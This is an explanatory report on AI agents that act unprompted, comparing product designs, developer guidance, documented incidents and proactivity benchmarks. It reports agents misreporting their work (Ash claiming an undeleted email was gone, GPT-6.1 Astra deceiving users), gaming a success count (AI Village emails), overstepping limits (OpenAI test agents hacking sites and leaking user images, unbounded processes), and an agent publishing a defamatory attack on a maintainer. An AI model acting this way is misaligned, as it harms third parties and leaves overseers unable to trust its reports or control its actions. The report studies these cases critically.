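ChatGPT's ordinary scheduled tasks leave less to the model, because the user chooses in settings whether notifications arrive by push, email or both. A scheduled visa check might report a slot by email because the user chose email months ago, while a dot could choose to send that particular message as a text.

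The dot can text only its owner, and only its owner can text it, so a private message about a visa can't reach the wrong person by text, as it could when an OpenClaw job used whichever channel had been used last. Diario TI reports that a dot also can't text in group chats, make phone calls or use FaceTime. If the dot needs approval, it texts a link, and the user must review the action in the app.

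It is less clear what a dot may text about. OpenAI says a dot will send "updates that may be relevant for you", which could include matters the user has never raised. Engadget's *OpenAI now lets you text your Dot agent* (2026) describes the messages more narrowly, as updates about tasks the user has assigned. Under that description, the dot chooses only when and how to report. An unexpected text about an expiring passport would show much more initiative.

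### Grok Bots and other rivals

Digital Trends groups OpenAI's dots with competitors Meta's Muse, xAI's Grok Bots and Anthropic's Claude Cowork, and describes them all as moving AI towards more autonomous, always-on work. Anthropic added another personal agent, Claude Duet, in the week before dots gained texting. According to Engadget, Duet began with a waiting list open only to people in the United States.

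Google tried a simpler design in December 2025 with CC, an experimental agent that reads a user's Gmail, Calendar and Drive and emails a briefing each morning. Users could also email it with requests. At launch, then, Google set the briefing's time and channel, and the model mainly selected its contents.

Grok Bots need less approval than this. xAI's *Use Grok Bot* describes a system called Auto Review, which checks each action, such as running a command or using a connected app, before the Bot takes it. Most actions then go ahead without the user's approval. If one needs approval, the Bot shows the proposed action and its details in the chat. The user can allow it once, deny it, or choose "Always allow", which can save a rule for similar actions.

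The Bot can also start work while the user is away, when a routine, a trigger or a message from another Bot prompts it. According to xAI, an approval request from such work expires after about ten minutes, while a request in a chat the user is active in waits for an answer. In ChatGPT, by contrast, a scheduled task that needs approval pauses until the user reviews it.

Suppose each assistant finds a visa slot at 3 a.m. and needs permission to book it. The Grok Bot's request will probably expire while the user is asleep. ChatGPT's request will still be open in the morning, but the slot may be gone. Expiry does prevent the user from approving an action hours after circumstances have changed. Either assistant could secure the slot overnight only if the user had authorised the booking beforehand, if the product allows it.

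The table compares the products whose arrangements are clearest.

| Product | What can start a run | What it can do without asking | How it reaches the user | What may need approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT scheduled tasks | A time, or a regular check for changes | Search, read permitted apps and report | ChatGPT, push notification, email | Sending messages or changing outside data |
| ChatGPT event-triggered tasks | Activity in Gmail, Slack or GitHub | Carry out the stored instruction within its permissions | ChatGPT, push notification, email | Sending messages or changing outside data |
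| Dots | An assigned goal, or background research when nothing is assigned | Read-only research, plus actions the user's rules permit | ChatGPT, Slack, Teams; texts for US Pro users in beta | Actions the user's rules reserve; every Wallet purchase |
| Grok Bots | A chat, routine, trigger or message from another Bot | Most actions, after Auto Review | Chat | Actions that Auto Review refers to the user |

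None of these arrangements gives a model general permission to create recurring work. In ChatGPT, the user normally asks for a task, and the product provides the finance update. Dots make the distinction less useful, because an agent that keeps working towards a goal can return to a subject without creating anything the user would recognise as a scheduled task.

### What developers ask their models to do

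Permissions determine what an assistant can do, but the model still needs guidance on what it should do within them. OpenAI sets out its general approach in the Model Spec, which *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls a "formal framework for model behavior". OpenAI published an updated version on 29 October 2026, a month after launching dots. The rules on autonomy in the September 2025 version, which dates from the month OpenAI introduced Pulse, may not match the ones that dots follow now.

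In that earlier version, OpenAI asked its models to pursue long tasks only within an agreed "scope of autonomy". The scope defines which smaller goals the model may pursue, which side effects are acceptable and when it must stop or seek permission to continue. The visa assistant's scope might allow it to search a second consulate's website but not to pay for an earlier appointment. A deadline of 30 November would serve as the stopping point.

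OpenAI also asked models to avoid side effects that their users would not endorse, prefer steps that are easy to reverse, and keep users informed. An hourly check is easy to reverse if the user knows it exists, so the model can follow these principles by telling the user about the check and how to cancel it. An unannounced check would be harder to defend, even if it did no damage.

The same document encourages models to volunteer relevant information, which is a milder form of initiative. A model that answers "there are no slots" could add that the office usually releases new ones on Mondays, if it had found this on the website. The model would be helping with an unstated need without acting outside the conversation.

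Anthropic makes a similar distinction in the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026. It asks Claude to interpret requests neither too literally nor too liberally and to consider the user's deeper aims. If a user asks for help with one bug, Claude should point out other bugs it notices but need not fix them. For the visa question, this suggests offering to keep checking rather than silently setting up the check.

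Anthropic also asks Claude to stay within the scope of what people have asked and authorised it to do. Stopping at every uncertainty during a long task can waste time, so Anthropic wants Claude to look for ways to ask questions while it continues with other work, or to make choices that the user can see and reverse. Claude should take more care just before a potentially destructive action, when a pause is most likely to be worth the delay.

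If Claude notices that nobody seems to know a process is still running, Anthropic wants it to bring the work to an orderly close or seek human attention before going on. A visa check that has run silently for three months might qualify. Claude would have to tell whether the user trusts it to keep watching or has forgotten about the check, and it could usually find out by sending a short message asking whether to continue.

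These are general principles, and developers can give more specific instructions for a particular product. OpenClaw tells its agent that when a user repeats a request, it should offer to schedule the work, then wait for the user to agree. xAI advises users to tell a Grok Bot where to stop. In one of its examples, the user asks the Bot to check advertising data and draft a budget change, but forbids it to alter the campaign or contact the agency.

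xAI recommends stating such boundaries for messages, publications, purchases, deletions, changes to permissions or live systems, and legal terms. Much of that list overlaps with the actions for which OpenAI may require review. But a boundary that a user writes into a request depends on the model to follow it, while Auto Review gives the system another chance to catch a mistake. xAI also warns that an approval applies only to the proposed action and does not reverse work the Bot has already done.

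## What have agents done that nobody asked for?

The most complete records of agents acting unasked come from research projects and from people who run their own agents, under looser limits than those in ChatGPT or Grok. To judge each case, a reader needs to know what the agent had been told to do, which tools and wake-ups it had, what it added to its instructions, and which channel it used. The reader also needs to know who is reporting the case and whether anyone can check the account against a log, because people who build agents and companies that sell them have reasons to make the agents look independent.

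### Six agents in a laboratory

In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) ran six OpenClaw agents and invited twenty AI researchers to spend two weeks trying to break them. Four of the agents (Ash, Flux, Jarvis and Quinn) used Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5, and the other two (Doug and Mira) used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Each agent ran around the clock on its own virtual machine, with access to email, the chat service Discord and the machine's command line. It could rewrite any file in its workspace, including its own instructions. An agent could be prompted to act by an incoming message, a scheduled job or a "heartbeat", an automatic prompt sent every 30 minutes.

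The researchers designed the study to show that certain failures can happen, which takes only one example of each, so the results can't show how common the failures are. The evidence for the individual cases is better than most, because the researchers could inspect the machines as well as the agents' own reports, and they published the full log of the Discord conversations.

The agents showed much less initiative than this set-up allowed. An agent that needed an email account, for example, could have written the remaining steps into HEARTBEAT.md and worked through them at successive heartbeats. Shapira and colleagues found that the agents did this very rarely, if at all. The agents usually asked for detailed instructions instead, and Ash did so even when told to act autonomously.

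Software faults may explain part of this. Scheduled tasks often failed to fire, and Ash had no working cron jobs for the first few days. As a result, a person helped with most actions that looked autonomous, by noticing a failure, restarting a job or telling the agent to check its email. On 10 February, during the study, the team installed a newer version of OpenClaw that fixed some of the faults, but they still saw no agent use heartbeats or scheduled jobs to pursue a goal without explicit instructions.

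People close to the agents could also mistake human involvement for initiative. Some of the agents once seemed to be answering each other endlessly, and their owner panicked and shut Flux down. A user had actually been prompting them every few messages to write more.

### Requests that became permanent processes

After this false alarm, the researchers tried four times to create a real loop, each time through Discord. The person giving the instructions was not the agents' owner.

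In the first attempt, the researcher asked Ash to look for recently modified files and keep checking until nothing had changed. Ash found one, kept checking at increasing intervals for about three minutes, declared the files stable and stopped. This was sensible monitoring, but the researcher had supplied the stopping condition.

In the second attempt, the researcher gave no stopping condition. They asked Ash to write the time of its last check into HEARTBEAT.md and then watch that file for signs that it was out of date, so that every check would change the file. Ash started two background scripts, one to update the file and one to monitor it, and announced "Setup Complete!" Both scripts would run until somebody stopped them. The researcher then asked what would happen with ten files instead of one. Ash correctly predicted that this would waste resources and create processes that would be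 hard to shut down, but it left its two scripts running and offered to build a version that could handle more files.

In the third case, the researcher asked Ash to compare notes with Flux about their recent projects. Flux mistook its own earlier messages for those of a second copy of itself, and began posting its source code publicly to compare with the supposed copy. Ash diagnosed the mistake but did not step in. Flux sorted out the confusion after about six minutes.

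In the last attempt, which ran the longest, the researcher told Ash and Flux to respond to each other's messages with their thoughts and a further question. They did so for at least nine days. They also designed a protocol for coordinating agents, which nobody had requested, and Flux created a cron job to check for new messages from Ash indefinitely.

Shapira and colleagues put the exchange at about 60,000 tokens, which is less than a single heartbeat uses with full conversation history. The true total may be higher if they counted only the new messages and not the context that the models processed again each time. Either way, the more serious problem is that the job had no end date, because a job that uses few tokens can run for years if nobody knows about it.

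Flux's cron job is the closest of these cases to the visa example, because Flux arranged its own return without being told how. But the researcher had already asked for a continuing exchange, and Ash's user had asked for monitoring, which Ash made permanent. In the visa example, the user asks once, and the assistant recognises that the question needs asking again. None of the cases in this section is a well-documented example of an agent turning a one-off question into recurring monitoring.

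The agents in the study were poor at starting ongoing work unasked, and they hardly ever used scheduling to pursue goals of their own. They readily left permanent processes behind, but in each case someone had made a request that involved ongoing work, and the agents were poor at limiting it.

A request to remember something had a similar effect. A researcher who owned neither agent asked Doug and Mira to remember all their conversations with her, and each created a file that grew with every exchange. She then sent at least ten emails with attachments of about 10 megabytes, until the email server stopped working. The agents did not warn their owner about the storage they were using.

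Ash also published information that people had not expected it to share. After its owner asked it to summarise the previous day and post about it, Ash wrote on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, that someone had asked it to keep a secret, though it did not reveal the secret itself. In another post, which Shapira and colleagues describe as autonomous, Ash described its first week of sending emails on both Discord and Moltbook and named six researchers without their consent. One of them complained in the public Discord channel. When an assistant can post publicly, where it chooses to post affects the people it mentions as well as its user.

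An agent's own account of what it has done is not reliable. In the case of the secret, the same person had asked Ash to delete an email. Ash had no tool for this, so it suggested resetting its email set-up on the local machine, and did so after she approved this twice. It then claimed to have deleted the secret, but Ash's owner opened the mailbox on the email provider's website and found the message still there.

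### An email to a philosopher

In late February 2026, Henry Shevlin, a philosopher at the University of Cambridge who studies whether AI systems could be conscious, received an email about his work from a sender that described itself as a Claude Sonnet model running as an autonomous agent with memory that lasted between sessions. According to Futurism, the agent named a recent paper of his and said that the agent itself was in an unusual position relative to the questions he studied. After Shevlin posted about the email on social media, more agents that had seen the post emailed him with questions.

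At first, the only evidence that an agent had sent the email was the email itself. The security blog flyingpenguin raised this objection in a post titled *Cambridge Philosopher Says Anthropic Sent Russell's Teapot to His Inbox*. A person could have written the message, or asked an ordinary chatbot to write it, and then sent it by hand.

Alexander Yue, a student at Stanford University, came forward a few weeks later. In Fast Company's *What happens when an AI agent decides to email you*, he said he had built the agent in 306 lines of code. He gave it persistent memory, web access and limited credits, and told it to decide for itself "what it wants to do" and "who it will become". By his account, the agent noticed that its resources were limited, concluded each session had to be meaningful, and began reading philosophy papers. It then emailed Shevlin and two other researchers, one at Anthropic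 and one at Google DeepMind.

If Yue's account is right, the agent chose the subject, the recipients and what to write. Yue had given it that freedom in advance. His instructions also make the choice of subject less surprising. He had asked the agent who it would become, which pointed it towards questions of identity, and there is plenty of writing on AI and consciousness for it to find. Shevlin said that models tend to talk about consciousness because humans do and they learn from human text.

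The email also falls outside this report's definition of unprompted initiative, because it didn't serve any need Yue had. Shevlin may have enjoyed it, but he wasn't the agent's user. The case is better evidence that an agent with an open-ended instruction may contact strangers.

The evidence is still personal testimony. Yue's explanation fits the email, but Fast Company cites no logs and does not report what started each session. Shevlin replied, but the agent couldn't read his answer, which Yue attributed to a possible error. The other two researchers did not write back, so the correspondence provided no further evidence.

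### The AI Village's thank-you emails

Much better records exist for the AI Village, a public experiment run by the non-profit Sage. Its agents share a group chat and work towards goals that the organisers set. Each has a computer and a Google account with email. Asterisk's *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* explains that at the start of each session, the harness gives an agent its goal, recent chat messages and a file of memories. The agent takes one action at a time, such as a click or a message. After 40 actions, it chooses what to add to the file before the next session.

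On 22 December 2025, the organisers asked ten agents to do as many random acts of kindness as they could by the end of the week. AI Digest's *Do random acts of kindness!* (2025), the project's own record, reproduces the message, which encouraged the agents to try different approaches and help a variety of people. Each act would count only if the agent got confirmation that the person appreciated it.

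The message did not mention email, but most of the agents' acts of kindness were unsolicited thank-you emails. On the first day, Claude Opus 4.5 sent 11 and Claude Haiku sent 24. By Christmas Day, the total was 157 acts of kindness, and the recipients included some of the best-known people in computing. These numbers come from a summary by Claude Sonnet 4.5, and AI Digest warns that the summary may contain inaccuracies.

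One email went to Rob Pike, who helped create the Go programming language and the UTF-8 standard for encoding text. He responded furiously on social media. *How Rob Pike got spammed with an AI slop “act of kindness”* (Willison, 2025) reconstructs the episode from public transcripts on the project's website. At 18:37 UTC on Christmas Day, Claude Opus 4.5 reported that it had found Pike's address in a public record of changes to Go's code. Three sessions in a row ended before it had finished the message, but it started another each time and reported success at 18:43.

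According to the log, Opus 4.5 confirmed that it had clicked Send, that Gmail had displayed "Message sent", and that the number of messages in the Sent folder had risen from 58 to 59. It then marked the act of kindness as complete, although it had no confirmation that Pike appreciated the email, which was the organisers' condition for counting the act.

Another agent, GPT-5.2, made such confirmation less likely by including "no reply needed" in the subject line of a thank-you email to The Carpentries, a non-profit that teaches computing skills to researchers. According to the AI Digest summary, the campaign had produced only one confirmed positive response by Christmas Day, from someone with a chair-caning business. Under the organisers' rule, the count would therefore have fallen from 157 acts to about one.

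The organisers had asked the agents to do kind things for a variety of people and given them little besides a computer, so the agents were likely to contact strangers, though they chose the channel, the recipients and the words themselves. Their most revealing addition was how they measured success, because it let the campaign continue when almost nobody had said they welcomed it.

The emails stopped after people complained. Dan Abramov, a software developer, told Opus 4.5 that spam was not kindness and asked it to inform the other agents. Guido van Rossum, the creator of Python, replied only "Stop." The organisers then told the agents not to email anyone who hadn't contacted them first, and soon also barred them from submitting code or commenting on GitHub. The agents complied and began writing themselves guidance about consent.

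The organisers had an earlier warning. Willison quotes a November post in which they reported that Claude agents had sent about 300 emails to charities and games journalists in two weeks. Most of the emails contained factual errors, and the agents had invented most of the addresses. Adam Binksmith, one of the project's creators, acknowledged that the team should probably have changed the prompt sooner.

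Willison at first thought the organisers should have disabled the agents' email accounts instead of relying on a prompt. He then realised this would not be enough, since an agent with unrestricted browser access could sign up for an account elsewhere.

### The post about a matplotlib maintainer

In February 2026, an OpenClaw agent called MJ Rathbun offered a change to matplotlib, a widely used Python library for drawing charts. The change responded to an issue labelled "Good first issue", about a minor performance improvement (Willison, 2026). Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, rejected it. He explains, in a passage quoted in Daring Fireball's *An OpenClaw AI Agent Wrote and Published a Hit Piece* (2026), that the project requires a human who can show that they understand any new code.

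The agent replied with a link to a blog post it had published about Shambaugh. He describes it as a 1,100-word defamatory rant meant to damage his reputation and shame him into accepting the code.

Shambaugh investigated the agent in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, a series of posts on The Shamblog. With help from a reader, he collected its activity records from GitHub and posted them for download. They show the agent working at regular intervals, day and night, from Tuesday evening to Friday morning. It published the attack eight hours into this 59-hour stretch.

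This pattern is strong evidence that software carried out the individual steps, but weaker evidence about who had the idea. A person could have sent the agent one short instruction to retaliate and then gone to bed, and the GitHub records would look the same.

The agent's operator later came forward anonymously, and The Shamblog published their explanation. The operator had told the agent to find and fix bugs in scientific open-source software. They also told it to create and manage its own cron reminders for almost everything, including checking for mentions and responding to comments. When it reported a comment to them, they usually answered with something like "you respond, dont ask me".

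The operator had also told the agent to blog frequently, so that they could read routine reports on its work there instead of receiving messages. This was convenient for the operator, but the blog was public, so anyone could read what the agent wrote about other people as soon as it was posted.

The operator denied ordering the attack and said they had not read it before the agent published it. However, their statement includes the words "I did tell it what to say or how to respond", in a passage that otherwise denies responsibility. They probably left out "not", but this is uncertain because the operator is anonymous and unverified.

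The operator also shared the file that defined the agent's personality. It described the agent as a "scientific programming God" and included instructions to have strong opinions, support free speech and not back down when it was right. It also contained a rule, in cruder words, against being unpleasant to people, and no instruction to attack individuals. OpenClaw agents can edit this file, and the operator said they did not know when the lines about free speech and not backing down had first appeared or changed. Either the operator or the agent could therefore have written the instructions that made a hostile response more likely.

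Shambaugh gave three explanations and estimated their probabilities:

- The agent wrote and published the post without the operator directing or approving it (75 per cent).
- The operator directed the attack, or saw it happening and approved it (20 per cent).
- A human wrote the post while pretending to be an agent, or prompted it in an ordinary chat (5 per cent).

Shambaugh's evidence for the first explanation is the speed and volume of the agent's work, factual errors typical of language models, and the clear difference between its prose and the operator's. The agent also apologised during the same period and attacked nobody else, which would be unusual for a troll.

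The operator could still have asked for the attack, since they could message the agent at any time during the 59 hours. They waited six days to come forward, did so anonymously, and may have invented the personality file. Shambaugh has no logs of the agent's activity beyond what it did on GitHub. The operator's messages to the agent would show whether anyone had asked for the attack.

Even on the first explanation, the operator had arranged most of what made the post possible: the agent's wake-ups, its blog and its general duty to respond to comments without consulting anyone. The agent itself would have decided to research Shambaugh and attack him by name. Which explanation is true matters a good deal for judging the agent's initiative, but Shambaugh argues that it hardly matters to people who might be targets, since a tool that harasses on command is as worrying as one that does so by itself.

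### Useful surprises from dots

OpenAI's dots provide the best-known examples of welcome help, but there is less evidence for them. In one of OpenAI's launch examples, a tester had forgotten to bill a publication for an article. According to Engadget's *Dots are OpenAI's new personal agents*, the tester's dot noticed, prepared an invoice, and sent it after the tester approved.

The dot's restraint is partly due to the product's design, since its background research is read-only. According to Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Dots Run Read-Only Research When Nobody Is Asking*, a dot can also save private notes as it reads. The dot could have found the missing invoice through this research, but it needed other tools to send the invoice.

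As far as the story shows, the tester hadn't mentioned the invoice, but they were using a product designed to look for overlooked work, so this is a case of standing permission. OpenAI chose the story for a product launch, so it can't be used to estimate how many invoices dots miss, or how many they prepare for work the user did for free.

OpenAI's *At Holiday Extras, dots get to work before anyone asks* describes a similar case at a British travel company. The day after a new app feature launched, Liam Thompson, the company's vice-president of AI innovation, received a report from his dot on how the feature was performing. The dot had noticed the launch and gathered figures from the company's database. Thompson says he hadn't asked for the report. His colleague David Lee's dot flagged some access keys that needed retiring and searched Lee's email for people who might be affected.

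The account has some credibility because named people are describing their own work. But it appears on the seller's website without logs, so readers can't see what the dots had been told before. Thompson says he spends at least two hours a day talking to his dot, including morning and evening briefings. He could easily have made his interest in the launch obvious in those conversations. The report would then have met an implied need, which would still be useful but easier to explain.

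Alexander Embiricos, who leads OpenAI's product team for businesses, has described two more cases. Infobae's *OpenAI busca ampliar su nuevo asistente dots* (2026), relaying a TechCrunch report, says that an early version of his dot warned him about a meeting three minutes before it began. The meeting was worth reporting, but the warning left him hardly any time to act. Embiricos also said that an engineer at a drone start-up had told him about a dot that detected a service outage, analysed it and gave the engineer information for fixing it before the engineer had noticed the problem.

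TechCrunch got the outage story from Embiricos, who got it from the engineer. The most useful detail is missing: whether the engineer had ever asked the dot to watch the service. If he had, the dot was carrying out an assigned monitoring task well. TechCrunch's own trial offers some independent support for the general claim, since it found that dots do anticipate calendar conflicts and deadlines, though not always in time.

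Embiricos explained that, at regular intervals, dots review the information they have about the user, past conversations and connected sources to look for ways to be more useful. So the product triggers these reviews, and the model contributes what it finds and proposes.

The journalist Casey Newton also tested a dot. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Unveils Dots, a Paid Work-Focused AI Agent, at Dev Day* (2026) reports that the dot declined a radio interview that clashed with his schedule, drafted an email to a lawyer about a new holiday policy and helped fill in an insurance form. The report doesn't say which of these Newton had requested. Declining the interview was the most consequential action, because the dot's answer went to someone else. If Newton hadn't asked it to turn down clashing invitations, it gave up an opportunity on his behalf.

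By December, OpenAI was promising more help of this kind. *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* says that a dot will notice when a television the user recently bought drops in price, check the shop's price-match policy and start a refund request once the user approves. This is a marketing example, and OpenAI doesn't present it as something that happened to a particular user. It is fairly close to the visa example, since the dot returns to a purchase the user has finished with.

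The same announcement introduced a view that shows what a dot is working on and what it is "keeping an eye on in the background". Users could find monitoring there that they never requested. If they publish what they find, along with the earlier conversations, they could supply the evidence the stories about dots now lack.

### Overreach in OpenAI's own tests

OpenAI has also disclosed unrequested actions that were clearly harmful. The day before it launched dots, it shelved a more powerful version of its Astra model. Business Standard's *OpenAI takes on Meta with always-on Dots agent in enterprise AI push* reports that the model had been very willing to mislead users about its actions. Newsroom America identifies it as GPT-6.1 Astra and says it regularly deceived users about what it had and hadn't done. OpenAI considers the earlier GPT-6 Astra, which powers dots, much better aligned.

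This kind of deception is especially troublesome in an agent that works unasked. Users will at least notice if a report they asked for never arrives, but they may have only the agent's own account of work they didn't know about.

In other disclosed cases, agents went far beyond their assigned work during internal testing. Business Standard reports that OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and an Australian government health website. It also cites a Reuters report that OpenAI said its agents had leaked 53 images belonging to ChatGPT users. These were not attempts to help a user. Two months after the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI was still working out the full extent of its agents' activity, which shows that even a developer with access to an agent's internal records may need months to establish what it did.

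### Sorting the cases

The table sorts the main cases by how much someone had already specified and by the evidence for what happened. Where the degree of prompting depends on testimony, the classification assumes the testimony is true.

| Case | Degree of prompting | What the agent added | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ash's file monitor | Explicit request to monitor | Two background scripts with no end | Strong: researchers' observations and published conversation logs |
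| Flux's message check | Explicit request for a continuing exchange | An indefinite cron job | Strong: the same |
| AI Village emails | Standing permission: a week-long goal | Email as the channel, the recipients and a count based on messages sent | Strong: public instructions and transcripts |
| matplotlib post | Standing permission to blog and answer comments | A public attack on a named person | Mixed: GitHub records for the actions, anonymous testimony for the instructions |
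| Email to Shevlin | Standing permission to choose its own activity | The subject, recipients and message | Fairly weak: the email and its builder's testimony |
| Forgotten invoice | Standing permission to look for useful work | Noticing the omission and preparing the invoice | Weak: the seller's example |
| Holiday Extras report | Standing permission, perhaps with an implied need | Noticing the launch and choosing to report on it | Weak: customer testimony on the seller's website |
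| Drone company outage | Unclear: the engineer may have asked for monitoring | Perhaps only the analysis | Very weak: a third-hand anecdote |

No case clearly belongs at the lowest degree of prompting, where the agent has no instructions to look for work or act. The content of the attack on Shambaugh comes closest, because none of the instructions the operator admits to writing called for an attack. But the operator had told the agent to keep responding and publishing without supervision.

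The strongest evidence is for actions that were wasteful or unwelcome, while accounts of the most useful actions come from people with something to sell or from their customers. This probably reflects how the cases became public. A stranger who receives an unwanted email can complain, and outsiders can then investigate. A helpful reminder stays inside a private account unless the user or the company discusses it, and checking the story would mean publishing the user's emails, calendar and conversations. The published cases therefore can't show whether agents' unrequested actions are more often helpful or harmful.

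## Do models notice needs that nobody stated and tasks that recur?

Published stories leave out the needs that agents failed to notice, since people don't report reminders they never received. Researchers can avoid this problem with a controlled test. They decide in advance what an imaginary user needs, omit it from the instructions, and count how often a model notices it. They can also count how often the model offers help when the user needs none.

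In these tests, models found a fair share of the unstated needs but missed many others, and some models acted at almost every opportunity. There is much less evidence about recurring tasks, because none of the main tests scores whether a model recognises that a task will recur.

### How researchers hide a need

A hidden-need test for the visa example might start with an invented inbox. One email confirms a flight to a conference in December, and another, from the organisers, lists the nationalities that need a visa. Seventy other emails are unrelated. The calendar shows no appointment at the visa office. The researcher gives the model all of this without asking about visas, then checks whether the model works out that the user needs an appointment and responds sensibly.

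A test for noticing unstated needs must leave the need out of the request but let the model work it out or ask about it. For example, the model can only guess whether the user needs a visa if nothing in the inbox reveals their nationality, but a keyword search would be enough if an email had the subject line "Book your visa appointment now". Researchers can also hide the evidence in earlier conversations or in a stream of events that the model receives gradually.

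A good test also includes moments when the user needs nothing, because otherwise a model that always raises an alarm would get full marks. Li, Pan and Wang (2026), in *ProEvent*, use two error rates:

- False detection rate: of the moments when the user needs nothing, the share at which the agent acts anyway.
- Missed need rate: of the moments when the user needs something, the share at which the agent does nothing.

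Neither the missed need rate nor the false detection rate means much alone. A model that always acts has a missed need rate of zero but a false detection rate of 100 per cent, and a model that never acts has the opposite results.

Much of this work builds on ProactiveBench, a test Lu and colleagues created to go with their formal definition of proactivity. They tested models on 233 events from real users' activity, using the same scoring, which can reward an agent for proposing nothing. OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini tended to propose tasks too readily, sometimes before it was clear what the user wanted. Most models could help when the user needed it, but kept offering unnecessary help even when told to offer only what was essential. Later tests found the same fault in newer models.

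### PROBE: finding a problem among documents

ProactiveBench concerned what a user might want at a given moment. In *Beyond Reactivity*, Pasternak, Rajagopal and colleagues (2025) tested whether models could find a problem that had built up over time. Their test, PROBE, has 1,000 samples, each with one hidden "bottleneck". They define a bottleneck as an important problem that the user can act on and that a limited set of documents reveals.

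They began with 235 profiles based on real LinkedIn pages. For each, a language model, mainly GPT-4.1, generated a description of the person's working life, including colleagues, priorities and frustrations, then generated emails, calendar entries and other documents to match. A typical sample has 79 documents, or about 108,000 tokens, and only some of them are relevant to the bottleneck. It also has about 25 possible actions, exactly one of which solves the problem.

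One sample concerns a simulated user called Connor Smith, who advises on company mergers at the accounting firm PwC. The model receives a description of his job, 17 of his working relationships and 26 possible actions. Smith needs a valuation report on bad loans for a review on Monday. The report depends on data from Sophie Laurent's team at an outside analytics firm, but the team sent the file in a format for the statistics program SAS instead of Excel. Smith asked IT support to convert it three days ago and has had no response.

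The model has to complete three stages:

1. Search: it picks out the documents that contain evidence of the problem.
2. Identify: it describes the problem, including who is holding up the work and why. "The data has not arrived" would be wrong, because the data is there but Smith can't use it.
3. Resolve: it chooses an action and fills in the details. The obvious choice is to escalate the support ticket, which requires the ticket number, a reason and a deadline.

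A human assistant might ask Laurent to resend the file in Excel, but that is not one of the 26 actions. Limiting each sample to one correct action makes scoring easier but rules out other sensible solutions.

The table shows results for some of the models. The search score, F1, combines the share of the model's chosen documents that were relevant with the share of the relevant documents that it found. All scores run from 0 to 1.

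| Model | Search | Identify | Resolve |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.65 | 0.42 | 0.40 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.51 | 0.43 | 0.40 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.46 | 0.42 | 0.38 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.47 | 0.43 | 0.36 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.19 | 0.42 | 0.20 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.29 | 0.04 | 0.19 |
| Kimi K2 | 0.18 | 0.40 | 0.18 |

Pasternak and colleagues describe the top score for resolving, GPT-5's 0.40, as a best end-to-end performance of 40 per cent. A model gets half a point for choosing the right action with most of the critical details, so this average over 1,000 problems could come from 400 complete solutions, 800 partial ones or some mixture. The resolve score also doesn't depend strictly on the earlier stages. DeepSeek-R1 scored only 0.04 for identifying problems, because it described them too generally, but 0.19 for resolving them.

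GPT-4.1-mini identified problems about as well as GPT-5, though it found far fewer of the relevant documents. Pasternak and colleagues suggest that some models make up for poor searching by reasoning to a plausible answer. Such reasoning helped GPT-4.1-mini much less when it had to choose an action and supply the details, and its resolve score was half GPT-5's.

### Where the failures fall

Most failures occurred during diagnosis. When a model misidentified the problem, it got the root cause wrong in 65 to 85 per cent of samples, depending on the model. It also often named the wrong person (47 to 78 per cent) or omitted the deadline or got it wrong (35 to 53 per cent). These errors overlap. In Smith's case, a model might blame Laurent for late data and miss both the cause and the person who can help.

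Once a model had identified the problem, it usually chose the right kind of action. Choosing the wrong kind accounted for only about a tenth of the remaining errors. Models had more trouble with the details of the action, and often left out a critical one or got it wrong. For example, an escalation without a ticket number might not help the user.

The models in the table received all the documents at once. Pasternak and colleagues also tested three established agent designs (ReAct, Reflexion and ReWOO) that had to find documents with search tools. All three ran on GPT-5-mini, which did about as well as GPT-5 when given all the documents. The best design, ReWOO, scored only 0.11 for resolving problems. An assistant connected to years of email also has to search, so the score of 0.40 may overstate how well it would do, although newer agent designs may search better.

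People found the task difficult too. Three annotators with degrees in mathematics or computer science each tried 25 samples, using a shortened version of about 1,000 tokens without the irrelevant documents. They averaged 0.71 for identifying the problem and 0.67 for resolving it, and one scored 0.46 and 0.56. These scores aren't directly comparable with the models', because the models had about a hundred times as much to read.

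PROBE doesn't test whether a model can stay silent when it should, because every sample contains a problem and the model must name one. The model has standing permission to look for work, so it shows initiative through what it finds. Pasternak and colleagues say that deciding when to act remains unsolved.

### π-Bench: needs behind a request

Many unstated needs come with an ordinary request. *π-Bench* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) has 100 tasks built around five simulated users: a researcher, a marketer, a law trainee, a pharmacist and a financier. Each user has 20 sessions with the agent, one per task, and the agent can use files and information from earlier sessions. The user begins each task with an incomplete request. The omitted requirements, or "hidden intents", total 524 across the 100 tasks.

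In one task, the researcher asks for a one-week meal plan costing 20 to 30 yuan per meal. In an earlier session he had given his height, weight and body fat, said he wanted to gain muscle, and asked for readable tables and fallback options. A proactive agent should use this information without making him repeat it. Claude Opus 4.6 immediately produced a high-protein plan in a table, though the researcher still had to ask for exact nutrients and fallback meals. DeepSeek V3.2 mostly followed the price limit at first, and he had to repeat his measurements.

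A second language model plays the user and tracks what happens to each hidden requirement. If the agent meets it without being told, the simulated user marks it "completed". If the agent asks a specific question about it, the mark is "inferred". A vague question such as "Anything else?" doesn't count. If the agent does neither, the user eventually states the requirement, which becomes "provided". The proactivity score is the share of requirements that the agent completed or inferred:

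proactivity = (completed + inferred) ÷ all hidden requirements

A separate completeness score is the share of checklist items that the agent's work satisfies, such as creating the right file or sending the right message. The user eventually supplies every missing requirement, so a passive agent can still score well while leaving more of the work to the user.

Both scores in the table are percentages averaged over three runs. The last column shows the share of all hidden requirements that the user had to state.

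| Model | Proactivity | Completeness | Stated by the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 67.0 | 65.6 | 31 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 65.5 | 67.6 | 28 |
| Qwen3.6 Plus | 64.0 | 64.1 | 26 |
| GLM-5.1 | 58.4 | 63.6 | 35 |
| Seed2.0 Pro | 58.4 | 52.1 | 38 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 57.1 | 60.0 | 47 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 55.6 | 60.0 | 44 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 53.3 | 57.8 | 36 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 43.1 | 61.6 | 46 |

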